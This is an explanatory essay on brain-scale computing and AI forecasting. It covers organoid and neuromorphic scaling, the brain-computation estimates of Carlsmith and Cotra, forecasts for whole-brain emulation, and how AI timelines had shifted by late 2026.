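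Electronic machines largely avoid the delays. A signal crosses 10 metres of cable in about 50 billionths of a second, and many connections can use the same wire in turn. The memory needed for synapses grows in proportion to their number, apart from a little extra for longer addresses. But if the share of spikes leaving each module stays the same as the machine grows, total traffic between modules grows too, and many spikes have to travel further. Engineers could find out how serious this is by running the same kind of network, with realistic rather than random wiring, on 10, 100 and 1,000 modules and comparing the traffic.

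### When joined modules become one system

Plans to link thousands of cultures or chips depend on the assumption that the result will behave like one large brain instead of many small ones. There is some support for this in real brains, which consist of densely connected modules joined by fewer long connections. Puxeddu and colleagues found that this structure is clearer in larger brains, where connections within modules are denser and the longest connections are more likely to join different modules. The correlations with brain volume were 0.47 and 0.35, so size explains only a modest part of the variation between animals.

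*How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that large brains benefit from keeping cells with related memories and skills in local clusters, so they don't have to exchange signals over long distances. The longer delays over those distances may be one reason for this organisation. A builder who divides a task among specialised modules would follow a similar strategy.

The links still have to carry enough information, though, as split-brain surgery shows. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million axons that joins the two halves of the cortex. If a patient then sees an object only on the left, the information reaches the right hemisphere. The patient usually can't name the object, because speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but can often pick it out with the left hand. Nearly all the neurons are still in place, but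 the two halves can no longer share this information.

The corpus callosum could carry roughly 2 gigabits per second if each axon fired once per second and each spike carried about 11 bits. Khantan's electronic link between cultures carried 0.375 bits per second, about 6 billion times less. His cultures were far smaller than a hemisphere and required less capacity, but nobody has shown that such a link makes two cultures more capable than one.

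The design of the links may matter as well as their capacity. In Puxeddu and colleagues' analysis, smaller brains were better suited to sending signals along the shortest path, and larger ones to spreading them along many paths at once. The researchers inferred this from mathematical models of the wiring and had no recordings to check it against. If they are right, one fast cable between two modules would be a poor substitute for many parallel connections.

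The case for scaling up is much stronger for chips and supercomputers. Software sets which neurons connect, so splitting a network across chips doesn't change its behavior as long as every spike arrives in the right time step. The fly network on 12 Loihi 2 chips worked this way, and an emulation would too, provided the connectome included the long axons between regions.

Living modules need a stricter test than synchronised firing. Suppose one culture receives a signal meaning 0 or 1, a second culture receives another, and the system has to report whether the signals differ. Neither culture alone can do better than chance, because each receives only one of the signals. Researchers would read both cultures with a simple program that adds up weighted spike counts and compares the total with a threshold. If the cultures don't interact, this program can get at most three of the four combinations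 right, or 75%. A reliably higher score that returned to 75% or below when the link was cut would show that the cultures were combining information. Repeating the test with more cultures would show whether the benefit grew.

### Development, bodies and experience

A brain-sized network without training or experience is a little like a computer without software. CerebroSim, with its random wiring, can't recognise a face or speak. Few researchers would claim that size alone is enough for intelligence. Plans that assume it usually do so implicitly, by including the cost of the neurons but not the cost of training them.

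Animal experiments show how much brains depend on experience to develop normally. In the 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for weeks or months. When they reopened it, few neurons in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens could barely see with it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no comparable effect. The kittens had normal genes and plenty of neurons, but they had missed the period when the cortex needed input from both eyes.

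Held and Hein (1963) tested whether kittens could learn to guide their paws by sight from seeing alone, without moving around on their own. They put kittens in pairs, with one walking and pulling the other in a small carriage, so both saw similar things. The walking kittens learned the skill, but the passengers did not until they had moved around freely. At least for this skill, the brain needed to learn how the animal's own actions changed what it saw.

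Some abilities need very little experience. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and Shiu and colleagues' fly model can reproduce feeding responses without any learning. Evolution shaped the genes that guide the wiring of both animals' brains, and the model copied the fly's wiring. These examples are good evidence that the right wiring can replace experience for some behaviours, but not that a large network will find that wiring by itself.

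Not every complex skill requires a childhood as long as a human's. At four months old, the ravens already performed about as well as adult apes. This doesn't shorten the time human organoids need, because they still mature at the human pace.

A machine may be able to do without a body more easily than without experience. Large language models have no limbs or senses, but they can hold conversations and write working programs. They learned from huge amounts of text written by people with bodies, and an untrained model of the same size produces nonsense. Their success suggests that a machine can get some of what a body provides from text instead, at least for tasks that people can describe in words. It is weaker evidence that a machine without bodily experience could control a robot in an unfamiliar room.

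For neuromorphic chips, training can take the place of development. Training has to succeed only once, because engineers can copy the finished weights to other digital chips. They can't copy learning into living tissue this way, so each replacement culture has to learn again. Researchers could test how much early experience matters by dividing young organoids into three groups and giving them structured signals, the same number of random pulses, or no stimulation for several months. They would then train all three groups on a new task and compare how quickly they learned.

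An emulation of an adult brain would avoid most of this because the original has already grown up. If the scan captured the right details, the copy would start with the original's skills and memories. It would still need a substitute for the signals from the eyes, muscles and organs, since a brain that suddenly lost all of them would hardly behave normally. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open how much of the body an emulation should include, and note that the model may need hormonal signals as well as sights and sounds. Researchers could investigate this in flies by running the same brain model with no body, with a simple body, and with one that also simulates hunger and hormones, then checking which version best predicts real flies' behavior.

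## Turning the limits into a forecast

Forecasters use the brain in different ways, so each obstacle to growing, building or copying one affects only some of those uses. Some estimate how much computation the brain performs and ask when machines will perform as much. People who want to emulate a brain aim to copy its design. Builders of organoid computers and neuromorphic chips borrow its material or its design, but can use any wiring that works.

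| Obstacle | Brain as yardstick | Brain as blueprint | Brain as material or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen supply and slow growth | No effect | No effect | Delays living tissue |
| Reading and stimulating neurons | No effect | Delays emulation | Delays living tissue |
| Scanning and proofreading | No effect | Delays emulation | No effect |
| Unknown properties of cells | Widens the estimate | Delays emulation | Matters little |
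| Memory, links and power | Limits any large AI model | Limits speed and raises cost | Limits large chips |
| Training | Sets most of the requirement | Matters little for an adult's brain | Delays chips and tissue |

A yardstick forecast depends on how much computation a machine needs and how quickly the supply of computation grows, so it would stay the same even if organoid research and brain scanning stopped.

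### The brain as a yardstick

The best-known estimate of the brain's computation comes from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) is enough to match the brain on any cognitive task, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

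Carlsmith relied most on counting signals. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each arrival, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For calculating when each of 10¹¹ neurons fires, he allowed another 100 to 1 million operations per neuron per second, which comes to the same range. He expected learning to fit within that range too, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. At the same 1 to 100 operations per arrival, Lennie's 53 trillion arrivals per second in the cortex would need 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

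He also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from parts of it that software can partly imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1 million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need far more computation and imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because these networks may do much more arithmetic than the task requires.

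Physics sets a rough ceiling on how much the brain can compute. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many useful operations per second.

These methods estimate an amount of computation that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a better design could use fewer. His measure also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, the main bottlenecks in large brain simulations.

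The largest gap is between having the hardware and knowing what to run on it. By Carlsmith's figures, $100,000 would have bought enough GPUs for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2020, and a single H100 now reaches about that speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Owning that hardware has not been enough to produce a machine with human abilities, so a useful forecast also has to include the resources needed for training.

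### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, added training in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a model with human-level abilities needs to run, using the brain as a guide.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model. Cotra used several anchors for this, including versions in which the model needs feedback after seconds, weeks or years of work. An extreme anchor counted all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution.
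3. Project how fast the computation available for training will grow, counting spending, chip prices and better algorithms.
4. Find the year when the supply meets the requirement.

If C is the computation available now, R is the requirement and the effective supply multiplies by g every year, the wait is

years = log(R/C) ÷ log(g)

Cotra's best-guess median for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, was 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her alternative medians as 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

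Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) explains why even 2043 came to look late. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold per year. Using data from the research group Epoch, John Crox found that it had grown 10.7-fold per year. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency had grown 3-fold per year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

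GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The retrospective puts human-level AI about twelve orders of magnitude away. Putting that distance into the formula shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 3.6 | 21.6 | About 2042 |
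| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 | About 2033 |
| Epoch's data | 10.7 | 11.7 | About 2032 |

The full models let growth change over time and assign probabilities to a range of requirements, so their dates differ a little. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with efficiency growing by a factor of 1.3 per year, so that the computation needed halves only every 32 months. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like that image benchmark.

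### The objections to anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted Cotra's anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that this hasn't happened, although Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers, mainly the continued fall in chip prices. He also mentioned algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the number that mattered.

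According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman mainly objected to Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of mixing very different anchors. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as single values. His point has held up well, since a wider range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates a much higher probability.

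*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the retrospective's fairly generous verdict, arguing that estimating the computation needed for human-level AI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The retrospective anticipates this objection and argues that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks lasting hours to days, would barely change the result.

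Nobody can settle this until such an AI exists, and agreement between a corrected model and today's opinions is poor evidence that either is right. But the formula shows that errors in the training requirement move the forecast date less than one might expect. If training took 1,000 times more computation than Cotra thought, the date would be 5.4 years later at her growth rate and 2.9 years later at Epoch's. An equally large underestimate of the brain's computation would delay it somewhat more, because larger models usually need more training data.

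Cotra has revised her views repeatedly. By 2022 her median was 2040. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year, according to a summary of her forecasts for her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She wrote in a post there, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She based her more recent revisions on what AI systems can do, and they hardly depend on the brain.

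### Dates for copying a brain

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy a computer able to emulate a human brain in real time. They estimated 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for a model with ion channels and branching cells, and 2063 for one that tracked where protein complexes are in each cell. They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the ion-channel level is enough.

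Hardware has fallen behind this schedule. At Carlsmith's 2020 prices, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the roadmap's projection for 2019. At the roadmap's growth rate, that is about seven years behind. Sandberg returned to the question in 2014 with a model that repeatedly drew uncertain dates at random. Assuming that human emulation ever arrives, the model's median date was about 2059, with a 50% chance of a date between 2047 and 2074.

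Some hardware forecasts have come true without producing an emulation. In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* described a simulation of more than a third of the human cortex's neurons and predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s would run spiking models of the whole brain. They now do, but the models' wiring is generated by a program, not copied from a brain. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) therefore ask whether the brain's complexity will now be a bigger challenge than its size.

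Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, and either could cost ten times as much.

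The US programme to map mouse brains gives some support to the mouse date, because it aims to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* also describes a mouse connectome as within reach and a human one as a more distant goal. The Allen Institute repeats the estimate of three to eight years for small animals, but one of its researchers co-authored Schons's report, so its estimate isn't independent support.

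Neuroscientists outside the field are much less optimistic. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them in late 2024, asking for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated each animal.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
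| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are medians, and respondents had to choose from a fixed list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human date is very approximate. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists contacted replied. Many respondents may have had little reason to think about emulation before.

The survey also set a higher standard than Schons does. It defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's, whereas he has generic emulations in mind. This probably explains part of the gap of more than 75 years between his date for a human emulation and the survey's. It doesn't explain why respondents didn't expect a worm emulation until 2045, since a worm has far fewer neurons than the animals Schons expects to be emulated within eight years. Schons might answer that the worm is unusually hard to record,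 but respondents evidently saw less progress than he does.

Respondents also disagreed about whether a preserved brain contains enough information to recover its memories. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers could in theory use one to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories, if they had recordings only from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. On the easier question of whether anyone could ever decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, respondents split into two groups, clustered around 10% and 75%, so a median near 40% doesn't represent either group's view.

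*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and human brain emulation later. An AI model helped write the memo and produced most of the appendices, so the detailed cost estimates deserve less trust than the main argument.

| Forecast | Mouse | Human | Main condition |
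|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2008 | 10 to 20 years before the human | Before 2050 | Ion channels and cell shape are detailed enough |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human only | About 2059 | Emulation arrives at all |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2065 | 2125 | Behaviour matches the original's |
| Schons | 2030s | Late 2040s | Success with small brains, and enough money |
| The 2026 memo | Before the human | At least about a year after AGI | Very capable AI and about $10 billion |

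### The latest of three dates

An emulation needs data from a brain, a way to translate the data into the behaviour of cells and synapses, and hardware to run the result. If researchers can pursue all three at once, emulation arrives when the last one is ready:

arrival = the latest of (data, function, hardware)

Suppose that affordable hardware arrives in 2035, a complete human scan in 2045, and reliable rules for inferring function from anatomy in 2050. The dates are only illustrative, but Zanichelli and colleagues give a reason to put function last. They expect wiring maps of large brains to become feasible while recordings from individual cells remain limited.

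| Change | Data | Function | Hardware | Emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2050 | 2035 | 2050 |
| Data ten years earlier | 2035 | 2050 | 2035 | 2050 |
| Data ten years later | 2055 | 2050 | 2035 | 2055 |
| Function ten years earlier | 2045 | 2040 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Function ten years later | 2045 | 2060 | 2035 | 2060 |
| Hardware ten years earlier | 2045 | 2050 | 2025 | 2050 |
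| Hardware ten years later | 2045 | 2050 | 2045 | 2050 |

Getting the hardware ten years earlier or later does not change when emulation arrives. A forecaster could therefore predict chip prices correctly by extending the trend and still learn nothing about that date. Getting function ten years earlier brings emulation forward by only five years, because the project then has to wait for the scan.

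Uncertainty pushes the forecast later. Suppose each of the three dates is equally likely to be ten years early, on time or ten years late, independently of the others. Only 12 of the 27 combinations give an emulation by 2050, and the average arrival date is 2053. A delay in any of the three can hold up the project, even if the other two are early. If each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of all three being ready by then would be one in eight.

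Funding or better AI could bring all three dates forward together, which would make them less independent and reduce the penalty. But researchers may not be able to work on everything at once. They would want to know which molecules matter before destroying a human brain to scan it, and they can learn this only by building and testing models of smaller animals. Some of the waiting times would then add up instead of overlapping.

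Function may also have a longer tail than the example allows, because an emulation that learns needs rules for how its synapses change. The 2026 memo describes these rules as the critical uncertainty. It proposes growing neurons, stimulating them in known ways and then examining their molecules. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

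### Forecasts for chips and living tissue

Dated forecasts for brain-like machines are scarcer and vaguer, and several come from people who sell them.

| Who | Forecast | Vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | Wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new kind of chip, possibly neuromorphic | Yes |
| Cortical Labs' researchers, 2022 | General biological intelligence might arrive before the artificial kind | Yes |
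| Cortical Labs | Up to 1,000 units in Singapore | Yes |
| Brad Aimone, Sandia | The main advantages will appear at brain-like scales | No, but Sandia owns such machines |
| Thomas Hartung, Johns Hopkins, 2023 | Decades before organoids match any type of computer | No, though he leads research in the field |

Tan's plan implies a chip between 2036 and 2041, but that is a goal, and he has not promised that the chip will think. The plan for 1,000 CL1s is a sales target, and at 800,000 neurons each, they would together contain less than 1% as many neurons as a human brain. None of these forecasts gives a date for a machine that matches the brain on a stated measure and also uses that capacity to do something useful.

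Hartung's estimate is the most believable of the five because he has good reason to be hopeful about organoids but still expects to wait decades. It also fits how slowly human tissue matures and how quickly cultures lose what they have learned. A specific chip product could succeed much sooner. For example, a low-power neuromorphic sensor might sell millions of units without bringing a brain-scale machine any closer.

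### Conventional AI in late 2026

Conventional AI can advance without any of this. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the number of hours an expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the leading model at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites fast-growing revenue as further evidence for early AGI, but also discusses AI's continuing trouble running a business and four reasons AGI could still be far off.

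Expert forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* later shortened the group's timelines slightly. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 among experts who were asked to assume that AGI arrives this century. Its strict definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI comes well before any human emulation on the fast forecasts, but at about the same time as Schons's optimistic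 date on the slow one, so the order is less certain than the memo suggests.

### Could shortages favour brain-like hardware?

A lasting shortage of electricity or memory chips could slow AI's growth. Power use is the first argument for brain-like hardware. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy about 20,000 H100 GPUs. At 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much as a brain. A company that could not get more electricity would benefit from hardware with even a small fraction of the brain's efficiency.

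However, Loihi 2 beat the H100 on energy only for small jobs, and data centres process text in bulk. Makers of conventional chips would also benefit from improving efficiency if power were short, and they already have the software and the customers. The Allen Institute suggests that the brain could guide the design of AI models that use less energy. Designers could use such ideas without building a neuromorphic machine.

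A memory shortage would probably hurt neuromorphic chips more than it helped them. An AI model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory, which thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold. Hala Point has only about 18 gigabytes for synapses, so the same model would take 56 Hala Points, or about 64,000 chips in total. A shortage limited to DRAM would be an exception, because GPUs need DRAM and Loihi chips don't use it for their synapses.

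If a competitive neuromorphic chip takes the 10 to 15 years that Tan has in mind, a shortage would also have to last into the late 2030s to create much demand for it. Shortages therefore give small, low-power devices that already work a much better chance than they give a brain-scale machine.

### Could AI remove the obstacles to emulation?

Advanced AI would help most with work done on a computer. An AI that could reliably proofread a human connectome would remove one of the largest items in the budget. AI could also search for rules that predict a cell's behaviour from its shape and proteins, or design more informative experiments.

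Schons doubts that gains like these would speed up the whole process to the same degree. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many require people to handle tissue. Chemistry and physics limit how fast those steps can go, and much of the skill they require takes years of laboratory practice. For example, if a 30-year project consists of 15 years of analysis and 15 years of physical work, making the analysis 100 times faster still leaves just over 15 years.

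The memo forecasts faster progress because it assumes much more powerful AI. It estimates that with superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, human emulation could take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Even then, preparing the tissue takes several weeks, and each batch of neurons for experiments takes one to three months to mature. Researchers would also need to test the method on at least one mouse, and probably several, before trying it on a person.

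The two positions are closer than the dates suggest, because in both, physical work sets the minimum time. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps of an existing science, while in the memo's scenario AI can reorganise the whole project and somebody pays to run thousands of microscopes in parallel. If the memo is right, emulation could arrive much earlier than Schons expects, but only after AGI, so it could not be the route to the first AGI.

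By then, there might be little demand for emulations as workers. At $2 per GPU-hour, the memo's 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, but each hour's worth of human work would still cost at least $8,000. These cost estimates may be too low. The memo puts the synapse data at 3 to 5 petabytes, and 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, unless researchers found a way to compress it.

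Cost matters less to people who want emulations for safety reasons. They hope that copies of trusted people could supervise AI, or that researchers could study an emulated brain to learn how human values work. According to the memo, emulations probably would not arrive in time, and small errors in how synapses change might leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane". Schons began his research with similar hopes for AI safety but has become less sure because AI is developing so quickly. He now puts more weight on understanding the brain and testing treatments, which would remain worthwhile even if AGI came first.
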